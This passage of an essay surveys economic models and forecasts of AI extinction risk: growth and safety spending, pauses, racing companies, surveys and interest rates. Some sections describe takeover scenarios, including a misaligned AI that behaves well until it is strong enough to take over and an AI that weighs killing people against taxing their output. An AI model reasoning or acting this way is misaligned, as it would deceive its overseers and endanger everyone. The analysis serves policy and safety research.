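In another paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction could make people less willing to prevent it. They start from the idea, familiar from the *Stern Review*, that a chance of extinction acts like a discount rate. The chance of one's own death works differently, because people who expect to die can still invest for their children. In a stable population, individual deaths therefore need not make a family less patient. Extinction would kill the children too, so its whole hazard rate goes into the discount rate.

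Suppose a programme costs $10 billion now and would prevent a pandemic in 30 years, a benefit worth $20 billion to the people alive then. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, the chance that anyone will be alive to benefit is 97%, and the programme is worth $19.4 billion. If people conclude that AI has raised the risk to 3% a year, the chance falls to 40% and the programme is worth only $8 billion, so they should cancel it.

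In this example, people revise their estimate of the risk from AI but spend the money on protection against a pandemic. The result changes if they spend it on making AI safer. Suppose a project removes a tenth of this year's risk from AI. If that risk is 3% instead of 0.1%, the project removes thirty times as much risk, and it is about thirty times as valuable if the danger lasts only a year. If the risk stays at 3% every year afterwards, the shorter expected future cancels out the larger reduction, as in Thorstad's model, and the project is worth about the same as before. It becomes less valuable only if people think the danger will get worse later or the project won't work.

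Growiec and Prettner accept part of this. They make an exception for cases where people believe a measure will lower the risk of extinction. But that exception covers every safety measure that anyone has a good reason to support, so the paradox is much narrower than the claim in the paper's subtitle, "Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It".

It is still a useful warning about fatalism. If people believe that AI will probably kill everyone whatever they do, they have less reason to invest in stopping pandemics or climate change. The paper contains no evidence on whether warnings about AI make people think this way, which is a psychological question.

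### Can extinction be put into economics?

Jones and the others show that standard economics can address how much to spend on reducing AI risk, a question that Jones says at first struck him as too open-ended for it. They give extinction a probability and a cost, and the calculations work without infinite values or astronomical numbers of future people. Putting the assumptions into equations also makes mistakes much easier to find than in a purely verbal argument. For example, Growiec and Prettner's low tolerance for risk depends on an implausible value of life, and Jones's spending shares leave out most of the cost.

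Economics can't determine the probability of extinction, how well safety research works, or whether extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it causes. In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Parfit would have strongly disagreed, and Jones notes that many people share the intuition that extinction is worse. Economists can add a term for what else would be lost, as Jones does when he counts one future generation, but they have to use moral argument to decide how large that term should be.

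None of these models handles a permanent loss of control that people survive. Growiec and Prettner include it in their definition of doom but give it a value of zero, the same as extinction. The models also leave out catastrophes that Lashkari asks about, in which nobody dies but a few people hold all the economic and political power.

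## Economic models of pace, rivalry and AI takeover

In Jones's models, a society that stops using a dangerous AI is safe from then on. That is doubtful if other dangerous technologies already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the risk of extinction can then be a reason to develop technology faster, even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival.

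### Danger from standing still and from moving ahead

State risk comes from living with a technology and adds up every year, like the risk of war between countries with nuclear missiles. Transition risk comes from developing something new, as in an unfamiliar experiment in a virology laboratory, and adds up with every step.

If all the danger is state risk, faster progress helps by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose the world must pass through a level of technology with a 1% yearly risk of extinction before reaching one that is safe. If that takes 50 years, the chance of surviving is 61%. At twice the speed it takes 25 years, and the chance is 78%. If progress stops halfway, the yearly risk continues and extinction eventually becomes almost certain. Returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth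 century again.

This assumes that safety lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why it might by letting people buy it. If *A* is the most that people could consume and *x* is the share they do consume, the yearly risk is

constant × A^α × x^β

where β is larger than α. In their illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling *A* then doubles the risk if people consume all the extra output. If they keep their consumption the same and spend the rest on safety, *x* halves and the risk falls by half.

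As people get richer, an extra luxury matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share on safety. The yearly risk of extinction first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and have also described for pollution. If γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1, the risk falls fast enough that humanity may survive indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, extinction is eventually certain.

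In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year now and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity then has a 65% chance of surviving for good. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If rushing added a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, the jump would lower the chance of survival overall.

If the risk of extinction were zero, people in this model should still want fast growth, but they should spend nothing on safety. When the simulation includes the risk, consumption eventually grows by only 0.8% a year, because people give up the rest of the 2% to stay safe. An economist who left extinction out would therefore be right about how fast progress should be but badly wrong about how much of the gains should go to safety.

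### When faster progress raises the risk

This result holds only if protective technologies speed up along with the dangerous ones. Suppose a dangerous AI will arrive in ten years and a reliable defence in twelve, with a 5% risk of extinction in each year between, or about 10% in total. If both are developed twice as fast, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk halves. If only the AI is developed twice as fast, the gap grows to seven years and the risk rises to 30%.

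Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion also depends on governments responding sensibly as people get richer. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse it, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. If nobody reduces the danger, faster growth can raise the yearly risk of extinction, as it does in the version of Growiec and Prettner's model where risk rises with consumption.

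Whether faster AI development raises the total transition risk depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. If developing AI twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the total is unchanged, because the work takes half as long. If it quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because researchers have no time to learn from one system before they build the next, the total doubles. Stopping development altogether would avoid all later transition risk.

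Safety spending can make speed less dangerous here too, if one precaution covers many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, costs the same however many laboratories are working nearby, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equations exaggerate the savings from shared precautions.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine the two kinds of risk and find that the safest growth rate is usually positive and "may easily be high". This rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from that version quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it an economist who ignores extinction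 would recommend growing too fast.

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply the argument to AI. Even someone who wants only to minimise the total risk should prefer faster AI development if three things are true:

- AI will soon speed up technology across the board.
- The danger comes mainly from the state of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
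- Policymakers will balance consumption and safety well.

They add that the argument has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI.

The first and third conditions look doubtful for misaligned AI. Companies can speed up work on an AI's abilities without speeding up work on methods for controlling it, and competition gives them a reason to do so. The argument is more persuasive against a general slowdown in technology, because that would delay vaccines as much as weapons.

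### Learning about harm before or during use

A society that wants the benefits of AI may do better to adopt it slowly while learning how harmful it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes serious harm seem less likely, so society should start with the sectors where the potential harm is smallest and add others later.

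If the risk is zero, each sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one. The table uses their formula to show how much longer a sector should wait when there is a risk. The two technologies start out equally productive, the old one improves by 1% a year, and the discount rate is 5%. There is a 20% chance that the new technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster strikes at a rate of 10% a year, and a sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being stuck with damage worth twice its output.

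| Yearly improvement of the new technology | Wait with no risk | Wait with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 15 years |
| 3% | None | 13 years |
| 4% | None | 14 years |
| 4.5% | None | 17 years |

As the technology's rate of improvement rises, the wait first gets shorter and then gets longer. A more powerful technology does more damage in the wrong hands, which is a reason to wait longer. And if it improves almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its benefits lie far ahead, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them.

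Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies will adopt the technology too early if other people bear part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If that is impractical, it could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

All this assumes that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm shows up only when people use AI, and more reliably the more people use it, so society learns nothing about harm by waiting.

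His model has two periods. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and also damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and people give the second period 90% of the weight of the first. Without any learning, they should use AI only if the chance of harm is below a third. The table shows how much they should use it in the first period if using it is how they learn. (The figures follow from Gans's payoffs, because two of the cutoffs printed in the manuscript don't match them.)

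| Chance that AI is harmful | Best use if they can stop later | Best use if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Full | Full |
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 30% | Full | 59% |
| 45% | Full | None |
| 60% | None | None |

At a 45% chance of harm, people expect to lose 0.35 in the first period. Using AI fully is still worthwhile if they can stop, because they will learn whether it is safe and, if so, can enjoy the benefits afterwards. This reason doesn't apply if they can't stop.

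Whether to hurry or wait therefore depends on whether researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory and whether people can stop using AI once they have found the harm. Gans's approach probably suits chatbots that give bad medical advice, since the errors appear in use and the company can withdraw the product.

Extinction fits neither model well. Nobody could learn from it afterwards, so learning by use helps only if smaller accidents come first. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would give no such warning, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, where trial and error is much less dangerous.

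### Counting only people alive today

If advanced AI could cure fatal diseases, delaying it would also lead to more deaths. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), Nick Bostrom considers the interests of people now alive. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human.

The delay that a given cut in extinction risk would justify depends heavily on whether only living people are counted. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. By this rough arithmetic, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify up to 16 months of delay. In Bostrom's earlier work on astronomical waste, which counted all possible future people, the same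 reduction justified a delay of more than ten million years.

A large risk can still justify a long delay if people use the time well. If the risk is 20%, halving it justifies a delay of about 13 years. If the risk is 1%, even removing it completely justifies a delay of at most 16 months. If there is no risk, people should build superintelligence as soon as they can, because each month of delay means five million more deaths.

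These figures depend heavily on how many deaths superintelligence would prevent. If it prevented only a tenth of them, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth 13 years of delay instead of 16 months.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), reports that in Bostrom's model a later pause can be worth more, because stronger AI makes safety research more productive. Bostrom also lists ways a pause can backfire. For example, computing power may pile up while companies wait, so progress is much faster when they start again.

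### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan asks whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to keep AI development from falling too far behind schedule. A country might need the second promise if it feared a rival would overtake it.

In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and researching safety. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control. The danger includes state risk and transition risk. What the company learns from safety research reduces the danger of all later systems, but nobody knows how productive that research is.

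Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The government allows at most a year's delay and caps the total risk from three leading companies at about 5% a month.

Without any safety research, the state risk of the final system would be 57 times that cap, so researchers must halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate, and the full reduction takes about 17 months. The government has 30 months, but development also needs some of the computing power. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the central estimate, the government cannot keep both promises, whatever its plan.

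One plan that works at 0.69 times the central estimate is to stop improving AI for a year and do only safety research. By the end of that year, the available computing power has quadrupled, so the company can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It spends the rest on safety until the final system is ready. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%.

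Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two years. If the government knew that research was as productive as the central estimate, a milder plan would also leave a risk of about 8%, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

If there were no risk, customers would lose that 13% for nothing. With a 75% risk, the loss seems well worth accepting, though Gan doesn't assign a value to avoiding catastrophe. The case is weaker if the original danger is smaller. Scaling the danger and the cap down together leaves the loss at 13%, but if the risk at full speed were 10%, the same plan would reduce it to about 0.6%, a drop of about nine percentage points instead of 67.

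The inputs are judgments. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The central estimate of research productivity comes indirectly from the same example. The group judged that strict risk limits would reduce the risk to 40%, and Gan calculated how productive safety research would have to be for a year's pause to have that effect. Other published estimates of the original risk are much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%.

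The case for slowing AI development depends on what safety research achieves in the extra time. If it achieves nothing, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario, because people spend longer living with dangerous systems.

### Racing a rival

Gan models the rival only as a deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. But the rival's speed may depend on the leader's.

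In a simple example, two equally capable companies can each work carefully or hurry. Leading the industry is worth 100 to a company, coming second is worth 20, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If only one hurries, it takes the lead nine times out of ten. The table shows each company's expected payoff when the risk of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one hurries and 20% if both do.

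| | The other is careful | The other hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 59 | 25 |
| Hurry | 83 | 48 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry and each expects 48, though each would expect 59 if both were careful. With the risk set to zero, each would expect 60 either way, so an economist who left out catastrophe would see no reason to stop the race. The race would even look useful if it brought AI to customers sooner.

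A greater danger can make cooperation easier. If the risk were 40% when one company hurried and 60% when both did, a company whose rival was careful would get 59 from being careful too, and only 55 from hurrying. Neither company would then want to break an agreement to be careful, as long as it trusted the other to keep the agreement and could check that it did. A company that expected its rival to hurry would still hurry too.

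The companies must also believe that the risk is that high. If one thinks the risk is negligible, it will hurry, and the other must choose between hurrying and losing. Better evidence about the risk could therefore change how companies behave, even without a new law. Governments could also make second place more attractive, for example by guaranteeing every company a share of the gains.

### Would a superintelligent AI kill or trade?

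The models so far take the probability of catastrophe as given. Economists can also ask why a misaligned AI would harm people, by treating it as an agent that pursues its own interests.

In a textbook model of trade, each person starts with some goods and exchanges them at market prices. This becomes a model of takeover if one trader is a superintelligent AI that wants as much as possible of everything and can kill everyone else and take their goods without losing anything. The AI can never do better than to kill them, because any trade would leave the others with something it could have had for itself.

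Without the option to kill, this is an ordinary market where people trade only if they benefit. People are safe in the textbook model only because it assumes, without saying so, that nobody can attack them. The altered model shows how much their safety depends on that assumption, but it doesn't show that a real AI would be able to kill everyone.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with an AI that also cares nothing for people. If people can credibly threaten to punish theft, the AI does better by trading. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can flee to whichever AI takes the least from them. If there is only one AI and nobody can escape, it may still want people alive and productive so that it can keep taking a share of what they produce.

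Suppose people produce 100 a year and need 30 to live, so the AI can take 70 every year. At a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth 1,400. If the AI could get 500 by killing everyone and seizing their property, it would do better to let them live. An impatient AI with a discount rate of 20% would value the income at only 350, so it would kill them.

Even an AI with no long-term interest in humanity might trade, because it can't steal goods that people haven't made yet. People could refuse to produce more than they need to live unless the AI paid in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor escape to a rival, and that the AI is short-sighted.

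The two models differ on whether people will produce anything that the AI couldn't get with fewer resources without them. In the altered textbook model, the goods already exist and nobody makes more, so people are only rival owners. In Thompson's model, people are also workers, and if the AI killed them, it would lose everything they would have made.

Thompson's reassurance holds only if the AI still needs those workers. If machines using the same land and energy could produce 200 a year after all their costs, replacing people would be worth 4,000 to the patient AI, and keeping them only 1,400. Its patience would then make it more dangerous, because it would wait while it built the machines. Rivals wouldn't protect people either if none of them needed human work.

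This is the same full automation that Trammell and Patel assume when they ask who will own the galaxies. An economist who accepts that assumption can't also rely on the value of human labour to keep people alive, and needs some other reason to expect them to survive, such as institutions strong enough to restrain AI or an AI that cares about people. In Thompson's case of a single AI that nobody can escape, people survive but permanently lose control, which is itself an extinction-scale outcome.

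## What forecasts, surveys and financial markets show

Most of the models above need a probability of catastrophe, and economists either make one up or take one from a survey. How high the probability must be to matter depends on the decision. The $10 billion safety rule in the earlier example, which removes a tenth of the risk, saves more living people than malaria spending if the risk of extinction from AI is above about 0.3%. Recent estimates of that risk range from below 0.3% to more than 30%.

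### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, together with "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers, from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

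| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are probabilities of a catastrophe that almost 90% of people could survive, not of extinction. But we can compare them with the 0.3% threshold by counting expected deaths. A 10% chance of losing at least 800 million people means at least 80 million expected deaths, the same number as a 1% chance that everyone dies. A 2% chance means at least 16 million, the same number as a 0.2% chance that everyone dies. So the rule is clearly worthwhile if progress is rapid, but may not be if progress is slow. This comparison counts only people alive today. Someone who cares mostly about future generations would want to know how often such a catastrophe leads to extinction,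 which the panel did not estimate.

The most widely quoted figures for AI researchers come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a time frame. The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

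The wording of the question affected the answers. Another group of researchers in the survey, asked about a catastrophe caused specifically by human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. That is higher than the 5% for the general question, although a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. In a third question, researchers divided a total probability of 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people, from extremely good to extremely bad. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that they gave the worst category, with human extinction as the example, a median of 5% again but a mean of only 9%.

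The results depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard to a version of the first question. The median before the event was between 40% and 60%, but people who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in existential-risk and AI safety work gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They are well informed, but many chose their careers because they thought the risk was high.

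Individual warnings are harder to interpret. In Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a safety researcher at Anthropic gives that probability for the next ten years. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better methods of alignment. In that case "most people could die", he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His forecast is conditional and doesn't include the probability that anyone will build superintelligence without those methods.

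*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The result is an interesting fact about the models, but it isn't independent evidence about the risk. The models learned from text that people wrote, including a great deal about this question and probably the survey itself.

In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). We can't infer from this how likely the researchers think extinction is, because someone might want to slow down because of a 1% risk of extinction or because of unemployment.

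### Why debate doesn't close the gap

People have disagreed for years about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups read each other's arguments and could win prizes for good explanations, but few participants changed their minds.

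The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up in which 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent two months in 2023 discussing AI risk with 11 people who were concerned about it. Afterwards, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The two groups were much closer on whether AI will cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group gave it 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do serious harm.

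Debate also failed to bring forecasters closer together on economic growth. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes another question from the 2022 tournament, about whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Superforecasters initially put the probability at 5% and AI experts put it at 25%. After the debate, superforecasters lowered their estimate to 2.5% while the experts stayed at 25%, so the gap grew from fivefold to tenfold.

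The essay's author, who doubts that growth will explode, blames weak arguments. For example, a recent model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti produces growth above 20% under some assumptions and growth at its usual pace under others. Readers who already find one set of assumptions more believable have little reason to switch. Their starting beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

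People can reason well from the same evidence and still disagree for a long time if they start from probabilities as different as the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. Suppose both groups learn something that is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The sceptics should move to 0.24% and the concerned group to 33%. Even if the evidence were a hundred times as likely, the sceptics should move only to about 11%, while the concerned group should move to 96%.

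Experts may disagree about extinction risk partly because some of them are unfamiliar with the arguments for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't show that learning about them would make people worry, since people who already worry are more likely to read about them.

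### Who has forecast AI well

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, though their six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate if read as six to 18 months.

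Some forecasts were wrong by a wide margin. Benjamin Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an important open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

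Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions in a survey about AI progress in 2025 were mostly close. The median prediction for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. For a cybersecurity test, the median prediction was 20 points too low.

Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's likely importance by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their average rating rose from 7.5 to 7.9 in nine months, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. About 70% of them still expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, as did 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. People who expect a good outcome may also see a substantial risk of a terrible one.

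These results are a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk that depend on AI progressing slowly, but they don't show that the people who predicted fast progress are right about extinction. Someone in 1950 could have correctly predicted how many nuclear weapons countries would build without knowing whether they would use them. A forecast of extinction from AI depends on how capable AI will be, but also on whether it will be misaligned, whether people will notice in time, and whether an AI that escaped control would kill everyone.

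Todd's scoring contains a smaller example of this. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, including many who badly underestimated what AI could do. They didn't need to be right about capabilities to be right about the consequences. Nor does a good record on the speed of AI progress make someone an authority on its danger. If it did, we should trust the leaders of AI companies most about whether their own products are safe.

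We can use the 2026 panel's figures to estimate how much a mistake about speed matters. Suppose the only possibilities are slow progress, with a 2% risk of catastrophe by 2100, and rapid progress, with a 10% risk. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the total risk at 3.6%. Raising that chance to 60% would raise the total to 6.8%. This increase is important, but it is far too small to explain the difference between 0.12% and 20%.

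### How economists treat extinction

The panel includes economists, but the published summary gives no separate figure for them, so we need less direct evidence of what economists think.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts expected rapid AI progress by 2030 to add only about 1.5 percentage points to growth over 2025–2050, compared with slow progress. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Cunningham (2026) finds this hard to understand. If AGI can replace workers and the number of AGIs doubles every year, the effective workforce soon doubles every year too. In a textbook model where labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce raises output by 59% even if nothing else changes.

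Some people defended these forecasts to Cunningham by saying that AGI could lower GDP as well as raise it. He replied that the pessimistic forecasts should then be very low. But the tenth-percentile forecasts, which respondents gave GDP a 90% chance of exceeding, were higher for a scenario of rapid AI progress than they were overall.

This suggests that the experts weren't thinking about disaster, but it doesn't show that they think it very unlikely. A tenth-percentile forecast leaves out a disaster with a probability below 10%. The median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, even if AI progress is rapid. Someone who agreed could give the GDP forecasts that puzzle Cunningham.

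The topics economists choose to discuss are another source of evidence. The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly polls panels of leading economists. Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026), a September column by Duncan Weldon, opens with warnings from AI company employees that AI might wipe out humanity. Weldon notes a cynical explanation, that companies might like to advertise how powerful their technology is before selling shares. He then moves on, "whether one takes this scenario seriously or not", to overvalued shares and the concentration of investment in a few companies, which he expects to spend around $800 billion in 2026. He introduces a poll question about how worrying that boom is. In an earlier poll, covered in Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, the center asked whether a productivity boom from AI would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many office workers.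 The panel was mostly uncertain or unconvinced.

In July 2026, hundreds of economists and technology leaders signed MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". The statement started a debate about AI's direction that, according to Axios (2026), involves many of the world's top economists. So economists don't ignore danger from AI, but most of this discussion is about outcomes in which people survive.

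In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Daron Acemoglu says the problem is "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He thinks companies may be building systems that pursue goals without the general good sense we associate with intelligence, and that different dangers call for different regulation. This is a disagreement about what AI will be like, not a calculation that extinction is too unlikely to matter. A system with distorted goals could still be very dangerous if it were capable enough.

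Other economists leave extinction out for different reasons. Weldon treats it as a separate topic, Trammell and Patel wanted to follow one set of premises, and Jones at first found the question of how much to spend on preventing it too open-ended for economics. Some economists may well consider the risk tiny, since Cunningham says his economist friends think ideas like his are obviously wrong, while his friends who work on AI think they are obviously right. But leaving extinction out isn't good evidence that economists have estimated the risk and found it small.

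### What interest rates can show

Investors also have to forecast the future, and they lose money if they get it wrong. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that we can infer investors' expectations about AI from long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation.

The argument starts with why people save. If everyone may be dead in 20 years, there is less reason to put money aside for then. If everyone will be fabulously rich in 20 years, there is also less reason, because an extra dollar will hardly matter. Either way, people want to save less and borrow more, and borrowers must offer higher interest to attract the savings that remain. In a simple model, the yearly real interest rate is roughly

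r = ρ + h + γ × g

where ρ (rho) is people's impatience, *h* is the hazard rate for extinction, γ is the curvature of utility and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. With impatience at 1%, no risk of extinction, γ at 1 and growth of 1.5%, the real rate is 2.5%. A hazard rate of 3% a year would raise it to 5.5%, and growth of 20% would raise it to 21%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported the point about growing rich with data from many countries, where higher long-term real interest rates tend to go with faster growth. For the point about extinction, they cited earlier research on how people save when they expect to die. During the Cold War, for example, Americans who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that real rates were too low for investors to be expecting either kind of transformation within about 30 years.

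Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5% a year above inflation in early 2023, and about 2.5% for much of 2025. Both rates are far below 21%, so investors as a group were clearly not counting on explosive growth. It is much harder to tell whether they saw a moderate risk of extinction. The table shows how much a risk of extinction would add to the interest rate on a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years.

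| Chance that the payment will be worthless | Addition to the yearly real rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

A 10% risk of extinction adds only about a third of a percentage point to the real interest rate on 30-year bonds. That rate rose by about two points in 2022 alone, when central banks were fighting inflation, so nobody could pick out an effect that small. Interest rates are therefore useful evidence against the idea that investors expect AI to kill everyone soon, but we can't use them to tell whether investors put the risk at 1% or 10%.

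The payment could also be worthless because governments no longer honour their debts, or nearly worthless because everyone has become a hundred times as rich. The same rise in interest rates could therefore mean that investors fear extinction or expect abundance. Building data centres also requires enormous amounts of borrowed money, which would tend to push rates up even if AI turned out to be quite ordinary. Goldman Sachs, in a forecast Weldon quotes, expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028.

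A bet on human extinction can be paid in advance, which answers the common objection that nobody could collect on it. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky could spend the $100 immediately, in effect borrowing it at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. People who fear extinction can do something similar without a bet by saving less.

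The objection still has some force, because a small group could be right about extinction without having much effect on interest rates. Banks don't lend large sums to people who expect to die before the loan is due, so someone who expects extinction can spend only their own savings and a limited amount of credit. A professional trader could sell long-term bonds short, which makes money if interest rates rise, but the trader profits only if other investors become worried while there is still time to enjoy the gains. If they never do, the trader loses money every year until extinction.

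Investors may also make the same mistakes as other forecasters. If they expected AI to progress as slowly as superforecasters predicted, low interest rates in 2023 partly reflected that error. They don't seem to give extinction more weight each time AI improves. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bonds around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term rates typically fell. In their model, that means investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. In a February 2026 Clark Center poll, cited in Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), nearly 60% of economists said AI would probably have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

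## Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

Many critics think warnings about extinction divert attention and money from people AI already harms, for example through biased decisions, deepfake pornography or lost jobs. This is called the distraction hypothesis. Experiments have tested one part of it, whether these warnings change what ordinary people worry about.

### Who makes the objection

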